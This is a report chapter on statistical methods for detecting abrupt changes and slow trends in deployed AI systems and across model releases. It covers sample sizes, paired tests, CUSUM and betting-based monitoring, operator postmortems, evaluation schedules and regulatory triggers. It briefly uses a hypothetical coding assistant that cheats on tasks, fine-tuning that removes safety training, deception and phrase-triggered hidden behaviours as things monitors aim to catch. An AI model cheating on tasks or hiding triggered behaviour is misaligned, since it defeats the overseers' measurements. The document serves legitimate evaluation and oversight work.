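An evaluator who monitors a deployed system can choose the test dates and ask the same questions each time, so the methods of environmental monitoring apply more directly here than to a series of different releases. But ozone changes gradually, while a deployed system mostly stays the same until its operator alters the model, its instructions or the computers that run it. The evaluator therefore needs to know how small an abrupt change they can detect, and how soon.

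### How often deployed systems change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a provider offers one named model to software developers. Each query consisted of the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between queries but shift abruptly when somebody changes the model or the way it runs.

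The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. The study is good evidence that step changes are common. It is only weak evidence that gradual change is rare, because the method compares each day's queries with the next day's and would probably miss a slow drift.

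Hourly monitoring of this kind costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return the probabilities. An alarm also doesn't show whether the system has become better or worse. To learn that, an evaluator has to grade answers, which takes many more queries.

### Detecting a fall from 85% to 82%

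Suppose a deployed system answers 85% of questions correctly, and an update lowers the true rate to 82%. If the evaluator uses fresh items on each occasion, the number they need each time is

n = z² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and z is 2.8 for 80% power. This gives about 2,400 items per occasion.

Reusing the same items takes far fewer. Suppose 9% of the answers flip between the two occasions, with 6% going from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. The number of items is then

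n = z² × [f − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where f is the share of answers that flip. This gives about 780.

Pairing helps because items differ in difficulty. If the second test uses fresh items, they may happen to be harder, which looks like a fall in ability. Using the same items removes that difference, so only the items whose marks change matter. Of the 780 items, about 710 get the same mark both times. Of the 70 that change, about 47 get worse and 23 get better, whereas an unchanged system would produce about 35 of each. The evaluator can treat each change as a coin toss and check whether the coin is fair, which is the idea behind a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

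| Fall from 85% | Fresh items per occasion | Same items, 9% of answers flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20,500 | 7,000 |
| 2 points | 5,300 | 1,800 |
| 3 points | 2,400 | 780 |
| 5 points | 900 | 270 |

A flip rate of 9% is realistic. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly that rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model when part of its calculation was run at lower numerical precision, a common way to save money. The advantage of pairing shrinks as the flip rate rises. If the answers on the two occasions were unrelated, about 28% would flip and reusing the items would give no advantage.

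### Variation when nothing has changed

Some answers change between runs even when the operator has changed nothing. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness from word choice, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave about seven distinct answers per 30 runs (24%). The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different.

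These figures include every change in wording, even when the meaning stays the same, so they overstate how often a grade would change. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model, only 1.3% of grades flipped. Different hardware or serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Kübler and colleagues also cite research on reasoning models in which accuracy differed by up to 9% between set-ups that should have been equivalent.

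An evaluator can measure this background variation by running the whole test twice on the first day. They also need to keep the prompts exactly the same, because even small changes in wording can affect the answers. In gpt-4o-mini at a temperature of zero, such changes more than doubled the share of distinct answers, to 57%.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compares only two dates. It gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The result that attracted most attention came from asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

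A widely read reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A system that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, although neither can tell primes from composites. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's usual answer had changed, and that the study gave no evidence of lost ability.

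They had a similar objection to the programming test, which counted an answer as correct only if the whole reply could run as code. The June version often added text around its code and failed for that reason, whether or not the code worked.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored about as well as guessing would. But the March version looked much better on this set than the critics had found.

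The choice of composite numbers probably explains most of this disagreement. The critics used only numbers with no prime factor below 30, which are hard to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about two-thirds of the composite numbers in their range can be recognised from the last digit because they are divisible by 2 or 5. The March version may have recognised the easy ones and guessed the rest. The June version had largely stopped reasoning before it answered, even when the prompt asked it to. Its replies averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. The revised result therefore shows that performance did fall for anyone using those prompts, but it is still mainly evidence about how the model tends to respond.

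More questions would not have resolved the dispute. A fall of 33 points on 1,000 questions is far larger than the noise, and testing another 10,000 primes would only have made the original misleading result more precise. Tests on two dates also can't show whether the behaviour changed in one step or several, or whether it was still changing in June.

### Later tests and the samples they need

Researchers have since developed tests that are more sensitive to small changes. Kübler and colleagues compare right and wrong answers item by item. On 25,282 items, the lower-precision version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.79 points below the original, a drop that would occur by chance in only about 2 of 100,000 comparisons. An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent would have overestimated the uncertainty and could have missed the drop.

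They also say their method can confidently detect a fall of 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. A larger Llama model lost 0.29 points on 20,282 items. Two of their three ways of combining the benchmarks gave a significant result, and the lowest p-value was 0.025. Because they tested 13 altered models, one result like that could easily arise by chance.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, have a model write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measure features such as length, emotional tone and how predictable the text is to an older language model, rather than correctness. They then compare two collections using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the whole distribution of a feature differs between them.

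To measure the method's sensitivity, they mixed texts from two OpenAI models in different proportions. With 22,000 texts in each collection, the predictability measure detected a shift of 4 or 5 percentage points in the mix but not a shift of 1 point, so a change affecting one reply in a hundred would probably go unnoticed.

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) put each prompt to both the original and the current system, scored the two replies for a chosen behaviour, and checked after each batch whether the evidence was strong enough to stop testing. They fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and tested whether the replies had become more toxic. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. In another experiment, they compared Llama 3 with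 a model that was much better at translation, and the test detected the difference within 100 prompts in nearly every trial.

| Test | What it compares | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | Translation quality | 100 prompts | Detected a large difference in nearly every trial |
| Richter and colleagues | Toxicity of replies | Up to 2,000 prompts | Detected the least altered versions almost 80% of the time |
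| Dima and colleagues | Features of the writing | 22,000 texts per collection | Detected a 4–5 point shift in the mix of two models, but not 1 point |
| Kübler and colleagues | Right or wrong answers | 25,282 items | Detected a fall of 0.79 points |

The changes in the table differ too much in size to show which method is best. The methods also serve different purposes. Features of the writing may reveal a change when the evaluator doesn't know what to look for, while graded answers show whether the system has become worse at a particular task.

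Evaluators can save money by choosing questions whose answers flip easily. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama ten times on about 12,000 questions with some added randomness. The answers to 5,604 questions never flipped, and the remaining questions caught more than 85% of the flips in later comparisons. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) goes further by searching for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model can alter the reply. It reports detecting changes at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that needs only the text of the replies.

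Such items are suitable for an alarm, but a score based on them would be a poor measure of how the system performs in ordinary use. They could also miss a new fault that affects questions the system used to answer reliably.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. This avoids a separate search for each system and lets the evaluator keep the same prompts after a change.

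### False alarms from weekly tests

A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time is reasonable for a single comparison, but not for weekly monitoring. If the system never changes and the weekly tests are independent, a year of testing produces 2.6 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 52 tests, the threshold for each is about 0.1%. Detecting the 3-point fall with 80% power would then take about 1,700 paired items a week instead of 780.

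Factories have long used *control charts* to monitor production. A control chart plots each result against the normal level and raises an alarm if a result falls outside fixed limits, usually 3 standard deviations either way. With these limits, an unchanged system tested weekly would produce a false alarm about once in seven years. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter version, which required their measure of change to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also to pass a fixed minimum.

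Control charts detect large steps well but small ones slowly, because they test each result separately. Suppose the evaluator can run only 100 paired items a week. If 9% of answers flip, the standard deviation of a weekly result is about 3 points, so the fall from 85% to 82% is one standard deviation. A chart with limits at 3 standard deviations would take about 44 weeks on average to detect it.

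A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Each week, the evaluator adds the number of points by which the score is below normal, minus an allowance of 1.5 points, to a running total that can't go below zero. They raise an alarm when the total reaches 15. A lasting 3-point fall adds 1.5 points a week on average, so the alarm comes after about ten weeks. When nothing has changed, the allowance tends to bring the total back towards zero, and a false alarm occurs only about once in 18 years.

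The evaluator must know the normal level accurately for this to work. If they compare every week's answers with the same baseline run, and the system happened to score unusually well in that run, it will tend to look worse than its baseline every week. To avoid this, they can store the original system's answers to several thousand items and use a new batch of 100 each week. Each new answer is still compared with the original answer to the same item, but a lucky baseline answer affects only one week's comparison.

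### Tests that allow irregular dates

The false-alarm rate of a control chart or CUSUM applies to each test, so if user complaints lead the evaluator to test daily instead of weekly, false alarms will come about seven times as often. An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the evaluator checks the results.

Richter and colleagues use a version called testing by betting. In a simple form, the evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. Whenever an answer flips, they bet a third of their money that it went from right to wrong. If it did, their money is multiplied by 4/3, and otherwise by 2/3. If the system hasn't changed, both directions are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. A 1939 theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore treat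 reaching 20 units as an alarm, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

In the example of the 3-point fall, answers are twice as likely to get worse as to get better. The evaluator reaches 20 units after about 55 flips on average, which takes roughly 600 items. That is fewer than the 780 items in the fixed test, although an unlucky evaluator will need many more.

The dates can be irregular because each bet is fair whenever it is made. The evaluator can skip a month, stop early, or run extra tests after an odd result, as in the triggered ozone schedule, and carry the money over each time. But they must choose the items and the size of the bet before seeing the answers. The guarantee also covers only false alarms due to chance. If the system performs worse at busy times and the evaluator tests only then, the test may correctly detect a difference that doesn't represent the system's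 usual behaviour.

This simple version reacts slowly after a long period without change, because the evaluator's money tends to shrink during that period. After 55 flips in an unchanged system, they would typically have about 1/25 of a unit left and would need to multiply it 500-fold. They could instead divide the original unit into twelve parts and start betting with one part each month. A change that coincides with a new part would then take about 1,100 items to detect instead of 600, but the test would remain sensitive to changes all year.

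Richter and colleagues' version trains a small neural network on the earlier replies to decide how to bet. It lets the evaluator set a tolerance so unimportant changes don't trigger an alarm. When they compared each model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. They warn that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that only one phrase triggers. The test also requires a reliable way to score the behaviour, which doesn't yet exist for some of the most worrying behaviours, such as deception.

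### Degradations that an operator's evaluations missed

Operators have much better access than outside evaluators but can still miss a change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year. From 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic began fixing the problem on 4 September, a month after it started.

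Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how hard the bug would have been to detect at first. Suppose it lowered accuracy by 50 points on the requests it affected. If it affected 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 points. Detecting that drop would take about 44,000 paired items if 9% of answers flipped. If it affected 16% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by 8 points, and about 100 items would be enough.

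Those figures assume that each request was routed independently of the others. But once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message, and some had far more trouble than others. An evaluator who sent all their items in one session might therefore have seen no problem, or a very severe one. Spreading the items over many sessions and times of day would have given a more representative result.

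A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April |

An evaluator who tested the product on the 12th of each month could have detected only the first of these changes. The first two had ended by 12 April, and the third began and ended between that test and the next. A line fitted to the monthly scores would show little or no trend, although users had a worse product for much of the spring.

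More test items would not necessarily have helped, because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A test that ran each task without a break would never have triggered it. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the direct connection that software developers use. An outsider who tested the models through that connection would have found no change and wrongly concluded that the complaints were mistaken.

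Anthropic had spent several weeks testing the instruction to write shorter replies and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One of many tests may show a drop of that size by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show it. Anthropic removed the instruction immediately. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to introduce riskier changes gradually. It says users who sent in specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

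## When release dates set the schedule

Evaluators can test a deployed system every week, but the developer decides when there is a new release to test. The ozone researchers' rule of three samples a week therefore has no direct equivalent for successive releases, though part of the reasoning behind it can still help evaluators decide which releases to test.

### What a minimum sampling rate estimates

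A month has an average ozone level whether or not anyone measures it. In August 2006, scientists launched 30 ozonesondes from Trinidad Head in California. Chang and colleagues found that the average from four randomly chosen launches typically differed from the average of all 30 by 12%. With twelve launches, the difference fell to 6%. Each extra launch helped because it measured air that the others had missed.

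If a developer puts out one release in January and the next in May, outsiders usually have nothing new to test in between. Weekly tests would only measure the January release about 17 times. In the coding assistant example, with eight releases over two years, the smallest slope the evaluator could detect was 5.6 points a year. Testing each release weekly, or about 13 times, would lower this to 4.6. Even unlimited testing could not bring it below 4.5, because release scatter would remain.

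Ozone measurements from airliners are a closer comparison, because flight schedules determine their dates. Chang and colleagues note that the aircraft record has gaps of several years in some regions. But ozone kept changing during those gaps, so the missing flights would have provided new information.

Whether data are missing between AI releases depends on the question. If an evaluator wants to know how the systems available to users have changed, the releases are the whole population, and undercoverage bias arises only if the evaluator skips some of them. But releases are only occasional samples of a developer's continuous internal work, so in a study of internal progress, unreleased versions are missing data, like the nights without ozone readings.

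The size of the trend, the noise and the length of the record affect trend detection in a series of releases just as they do in an ozone record. In both cases, detecting a trend takes less data than measuring it accurately. But an evaluator can't always collect a fixed number of samples per month, because there can be far fewer releases than that.

Wildlife counts provide some evidence that detection and accuracy don't always go together in other sparse records either. *When can we trust population trends?* (Wauchope, Amano and colleagues, 2019) took samples of different lengths and intervals from each of 29,226 records of waterbird populations across North America, and compared the trend in each sample with the trend in the complete record.

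A significant trend usually had the right direction, even when it came from only a few years of counts, but its size was often wrong. Infrequent, regular counts were also surprisingly reliable for direction but poor for size. Wauchope and colleagues found that a sample with no significant trend had to cover many years before anyone could be confident that the population was stable. Such samples were more likely to have missed a decline than an increase.

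These results may be somewhat optimistic, because each sample is part of the same record it is checked against. They are also averages over many populations, but an evaluator has only one series of releases.

Ecologists have had little success finding a universal minimum even for the length of a record. White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, studied 822 vertebrate populations and found that 72% needed at least ten years of continuous monitoring for high statistical power. An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 15.9 years, but found so much variation that it cast doubt on simple rules of thumb. The time needed depended on the strength of the trend, the variability of the population and the autocorrelation. Species traits such as generation length did not predict it.

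### Four schedules for eight evaluations

The evaluator can often choose which releases to test, even though they cannot create them. Suppose they can evaluate eight different releases, once each, and each result has a standard deviation of 3.67 points around the trend line, as in the coding assistant example. The table compares four schedules. The last column gives the error in the slope if the first result is 5 points too high.

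| Dates of the eight evaluations | Smallest slope found with 80% power (points a year) | Power to find 2 points a year | Error in the slope from a bad first result (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over two years | 5.6 | 17% | −1.5 |
| Four at the start and four at the end of two years | 3.6 | 34% | −0.6 |
| One at the start, seven in the last six months | 6.1 | 15% | −2.7 |
| All within six months | 22 | 6% | −5.8 |

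The schedules differ because of leverage, which is greatest for evaluations far from the average date. When half the evaluations fall at each end, all eight are a year from the average date, so the squared distances sum to 8. They sum to 3.4 for the even schedule and 0.2 for the one that lasts six months.

The third schedule is common because people often start testing seriously only after a behaviour has attracted attention, then look for one old result to compare with. Its detectable slope is slightly worse than that of the even schedule, but the single early result supplies about 82% of the sum of squared distances. If that result is 5 points too high, the fitted line at that date moves up by 4.7 points and passes within 0.3 points of it, so the analyst can't detect the error from the scatter around the line.

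Testing a second early release, so that there are two evaluations at the start and six in the last six months, would lower the smallest detectable slope from 6.1 to 4.7 points a year. An evaluator with many recent results and only one old one should usually test another old release next, if they can still run one.

### Eye tests at the start and the end

Doctors face a similar choice when they monitor glaucoma, a disease that gradually damages sight. They measure a patient's field of vision in decibels (dB), and the results are noisy. *Practical recommendations for measuring rates of visual field change in glaucoma* (Chauhan, Garway-Heath and colleagues, 2008) calculates how many tests a year doctors need to detect different rates of decline. On that basis, it recommends testing newly diagnosed patients three times a year for two years.

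Crabb and Garway-Heath (2012) used simulations in *Intervals between Visual Field Tests When Monitoring the Glaucomatous Patient* to test whether doctors would do better to group the tests at the beginning and end of the two years. For each schedule, they simulated 10,000 eyes that were losing 2 dB a year and 10,000 that were stable, with measurement noise of about 1 dB. They counted an eye as worsening rapidly if its fitted slope was significant and showed a loss of at least 1 dB a year.

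| Schedule over two years | Number of tests | Rapidly worsening eyes detected | Stable eyes wrongly flagged | Standard deviation of the estimated slopes (dB a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 5 | 58% | 2.9% | 0.63 |
| Two tests at each end | 4 | 62% | 0.5% | 0.51 |
| Every four months | 7 | 82% | 5.9% | 0.56 |
| Three tests at each end | 6 | 95% | 0.4% | 0.41 |

Grouping the tests at each end gave better results with one fewer test. In a clinic with 20 rapidly worsening patients and 200 stable ones, testing every four months would correctly identify about 16 patients and wrongly flag about 12. Three tests at each end would identify 19 and wrongly flag about one.

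Part of the difference in false alarms comes from how often the simulated doctor checked for a trend, rather than from the dates. The doctor checked after every test from the fourth onwards with the regular schedules, but only once with the grouped ones. A doctor who tested every four months but fitted the line only at the end would also have fewer false alarms.

Grouping also delays detection, because doctors can't identify a worsening patient before the second group of tests. The median time to detection was 24 months with three tests at each end and 20 months with a test every four months. Crabb and Garway-Heath suggest adding one test after a year, and more if its result is much worse than at the start, but they did not simulate this.

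AI evaluators would struggle to copy the grouped schedule, because developers rarely bring out four releases at once, whereas a patient can take three tests in quick succession. Testing one release four times at each end instead would raise the smallest detectable slope from 3.6 to 6.3 points a year, because the four results share the same release scatter. That is worse than for eight evenly spaced releases. The evaluator could fill each group with releases from several developers, but should include the same developers at both ends so that differences between developers aren't mistaken for a trend.

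### Why the best schedule for a line can't show a bend

Putting half the evaluations at each end gives the most precise slope but no information about the dates in between. Suppose the coding assistant cheats on 10% of tasks at the start and 14% at the end. The rate could have risen steadily, jumped in the third month, or climbed to 20% and then fallen, and all three histories would fit the results equally well. This schedule is best only if the trend is a straight line, and it can't test whether that is true.

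Moving some evaluations to the middle makes it possible to detect a bend in the trend, but makes the estimate of the slope less precise. The last column of the next table gives the smallest bend that the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting, measured as the distance between the true rate halfway through and a straight line joining the two ends. For the even schedule, this figure assumes that the rate follows a smooth curve.

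| Evaluations at the start, middle and end | Smallest slope (points a year) | Smallest bend at the midpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 4 | 3.6 | Cannot detect any |
| 3, 2, 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 2, 4, 2 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Evenly spread | 5.6 | 9.7 |

The schedules with a group in the middle do better than the even one on both measures. But a behaviour that rises by 2 points a year changes by only 4 points over the whole record, so any of these schedules would reveal only a very large departure from a straight line.

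*Impact of Different Visual Field Testing Paradigms on Sample Size Requirements*, a study of glaucoma trials, includes a similar compromise, with six tests at each end of a two-year period and two tests at each of the visits at eight and 16 months. This would make the standard error of the slope about 30% smaller than 16 evenly spaced tests would. Putting eight tests at each end would make it 39% smaller, so the compromise keeps most of the benefit while letting doctors check on patients in between.

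### Neighbouring releases with shared errors

The calculations so far ignore autocorrelation. A simple way to allow for it when the dates are uneven is to let the correlation between two releases fade with the gap between them:

correlation = φ^(gap / 3 months)

Here φ is the correlation between releases three months apart. If φ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.79 for releases one month apart, 0.25 for six months, and 0.06 for a year. Two releases a month apart then give about as much information about the average level of a behaviour as 1.1 independent releases, while two releases a year apart give nearly as much as 1.9. So an analyst shouldn't use a single correlation for all neighbouring results when the release dates are uneven.

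The next table applies this model to the release scatter in the four schedules and leaves the item noise independent.

| Schedule | Smallest slope, independent releases (points a year) | Smallest slope, correlation fading with the gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over two years | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Four at each end | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| One at the start, seven in the last six months | 6.1 | 6.8 |
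| All within six months | 22 | 25 |

The first three schedules are now almost equally good. Under this model, four releases on the same date share all their release scatter, so testing them gives no more information than testing one release four times. Real releases share some of their scatter, but each also has some of its own. Grouped tests therefore help most when the releases are as different from one another as possible.

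The gap between dates is only a rough guide to how much two releases share. Two releases from one developer may be versions of the same underlying model even if they come out six months apart, and a new model may appear a week after the last version of the old one. Suppose the first four of eight evenly spaced releases come from one underlying model and the last four from another, and releases from the same model share all their scatter. The smallest detectable slope then rises from 5.6 to 8.5 points a year, because a chance difference between the two models looks like a trend. If there were no trend, an analyst who treated the eight releases as independent would still report one about 20% of the time, instead of 5%.

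When fitting the trend line, analysts can reduce this problem by grouping releases that share an underlying model, but developers don't always reveal which releases are related. Adding other developers' releases also helps, although these may not be fully independent either, because developers learn from one another's methods.

Correlation that all releases share, however far apart they are, does not cause this problem. In its January 2026 note, METR says that because models' results are correlated, the error bars for comparing two models are somewhat smaller than those for either model alone.

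### When the choice of releases depends on the results

Many charts of AI progress include only releases that beat all earlier ones. Epoch AI describes this as the default approach in its own earlier analyses and METR's. The approach is useful for tracking what the best available system can do, but chance alone can make the records rise. Suppose eight releases have the same true score, and their results differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 3.67 points. The best score so far would still climb by an average of 5.2 points from the first release to the last. A chart of record-setters would show two or three releases on average, each scoring higher than the one before.

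This effect matters much less when a trend is steep. In the earlier example with 15 releases, the time horizon doubled nine times in three years, with a scatter of one doubling. Lucky results would add less than two doublings to the final record. Epoch's broad conclusions also held when it included releases that set no record. For a weak trend in a behaviour such as cheating, the effect could be as large as the trend itself, so an evaluator should include releases regardless of their results.

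Testing only after complaints can create a false trend across releases, as it can for a deployed system. Suppose the coding assistant's rate of cheating has no trend but varies between releases with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the first year, the evaluator tests every release. In the second, they test only releases that users complain about, and users complain when the rate is above average. The rate in the second year's tests will then be about 2.4 points higher, on average, than in a typical release. With four evaluations in each year, this adds about 1.6 points a year to the fitted slope, almost as much as the real trend of 2 points a year in the main example.

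Evaluators still have good reasons to test after an alarm. In the ozone experiments, extra readings after an unusual one improved the trend, but the researchers took them in addition to regular weekly readings and followed a rule set in advance. Extra tests can also show whether an alarm was real. Ophthalmology Management's *Visual field testing in the clinic* describes a study in which 19% of eyes appeared to be worsening before one confirmatory test and 11% after it. An evaluator can keep both benefits by recording the reason for each test, fitting the trend to the scheduled tests alone, and using the others to investigate particular releases.

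### When the test changes with the date

A third timing error arises because evaluators keep changing their tests. METR, according to its note, mostly writes tasks that AI systems can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. Such tasks keep a test useful, but later systems then face different tasks from earlier ones, and changes of scaffold add to the problem. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and AI systems, but acknowledges that its selection could still introduce bias.

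The best remedy is to run some of the old releases on the new test. Suppose an evaluator adopts a new test halfway through the eight evenly spaced evaluations, and the new test raises every score by the same unknown amount. The table shows how much precision the evaluator recovers by running the most recent old releases on the new test, with 200 items each.

| Old releases re-run on the new test | Smallest slope found with 80% power (points a year) |
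|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 |
| All 4 | 5.5 |

Re-running a single release recovers about two-thirds of the lost precision. Because the same system takes both tests, release scatter cancels out and only item noise affects the comparison. Re-running all four gives a slightly better result than if the test had never changed, because the old releases have been tested on twice as many items.

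The calculation is valid only if the new test changes every score by the same amount. A better scaffold may help a strong system far more than a weak one, so a single re-run could give a misleading correction. Re-running both a weak release and a strong one would give some evidence of whether the change is uniform. If the two scores change by very different amounts, the evaluator needs to re-run the whole series or treat it as two separate records.

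Running new releases on the old test is a weaker substitute. The new systems may have been trained on the old tasks, which would inflate their scores, and strong systems may succeed at nearly all of the tasks anyway. Conversely, a new test designed for stronger systems may be so hard that old releases all score close to zero. To compare the two generations, a test needs some tasks that both pass sometimes but not always.

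Evaluators also cannot re-run old systems once developers withdraw them. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it could re-estimate fewer than half of its earlier models, and those that remain available may not be typical of their time. A deployed system may also have changed under the same name since the first test. An evaluator can prepare by testing each important release on a spare set of tasks while it is still available, or by including a few open-weight models in every evaluation. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so a change in its score between two dates must come from the test or from how the evaluator ran it.

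### What the rules require

Regulators and developers could make evaluations more regular by fixing dates for them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, combines several triggers for evaluation. It applies to developers of the most advanced models who choose to follow the Code.

| Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
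| Points that the developer chooses and justifies, based for example on time, training compute, stage of development or user access | Run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests |
| Before a model goes on the market | Carry out a full risk assessment, including evaluations |
| A material change in the model or its use, a serious incident or near miss, or evidence that the last assessment is inaccurate | Carry out a full assessment and update the report on the model |
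| Six months, for the developer's most capable models on the market | Carry out a full assessment and give the EU's AI Office an updated report |
| Twelve months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if there are grounds for concern | Review the company's safety framework |

A developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the new assessment before it makes the change available, but only if it judges the change to be material.

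The six-month rule comes closest to a minimum sampling rate, but it won't necessarily produce a new measurement every six months. Developers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They can also skip the update in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will bring out a more capable model within a month.
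- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model that has already passed an assessment.

These exceptions make sense for managing risk, because they avoid repeating work that would reveal little, but they are less helpful for measuring trends. The second, for example, lets a developer skip an update on the old model just before its successor arrives, when running both models on the same test would be most useful. Outsiders may also see little of the evidence, since the full reports go to the AI Office and developers publish summaries only where necessary.

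The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they meet the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start to enforce the rules behind the Code from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and any internal models it thinks could pose significant additional risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has a section on the reports' scope and timing. Anthropic says an April update gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of the reports. As with the EU's Code, a regular report can draw on evaluations done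 at irregular intervals.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases coverage on deployment. Its process for assessing systemic risks applies to models that the company has deployed externally and to some that it uses only internally. Testing during development can also lead to a finding before any release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It based that conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments. Testing at a fixed interval of several months could have delayed the finding considerably.

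Even if reports came at strict intervals, a weak trend would take a long time to detect. Suppose a developer tested a new release on the same kind of items for every report, and cheating rose by 2 points a year with the same noise as in the coding assistant example. With reports every six months, an analyst would need about 5.4 years to detect the rise with 80% power. Reports every three months would shorten this to 4.3 years, if the developer had a new release ready each time.

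## Rare behaviours and small changes across releases

A rise of 2 percentage points a year would be very large for a rare behaviour. If a system complies with 1% of harmful requests, such a rise would triple that rate within a year. Evaluators who track harmful compliance or deception usually need to detect changes of a fraction of a percentage point, and many of their tests record no instances of the behaviour.

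### What a clean result shows

Suppose an evaluator sends a system n independent harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true rate of compliance is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A clean result on AdvBench puts the upper limit at 0.57%, or one in 174.

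A limit like this provides little evidence of whether the rate has changed. A release with a true rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on 520 requests 59% of the time, compared with 77% for a release with half that rate. Two clean results in a row are therefore unsurprising whether the rate halved, doubled or stayed the same.

A few harmful replies aren't enough to show that the rate differs between two releases either. If both releases have the same rate and receive the same number of requests, each harmful reply is equally likely to come from either one. Five harmful replies would then all come from the same release about 6% of the time by chance. If one release produces none, the other must produce at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

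Clean results are more informative about higher rates. On 520 requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur therefore argues that the value of safety benchmarks depends on how rare the harm is, and disagrees with critics who think the benchmarks are close to worthless.

### Certifying one system and comparing two

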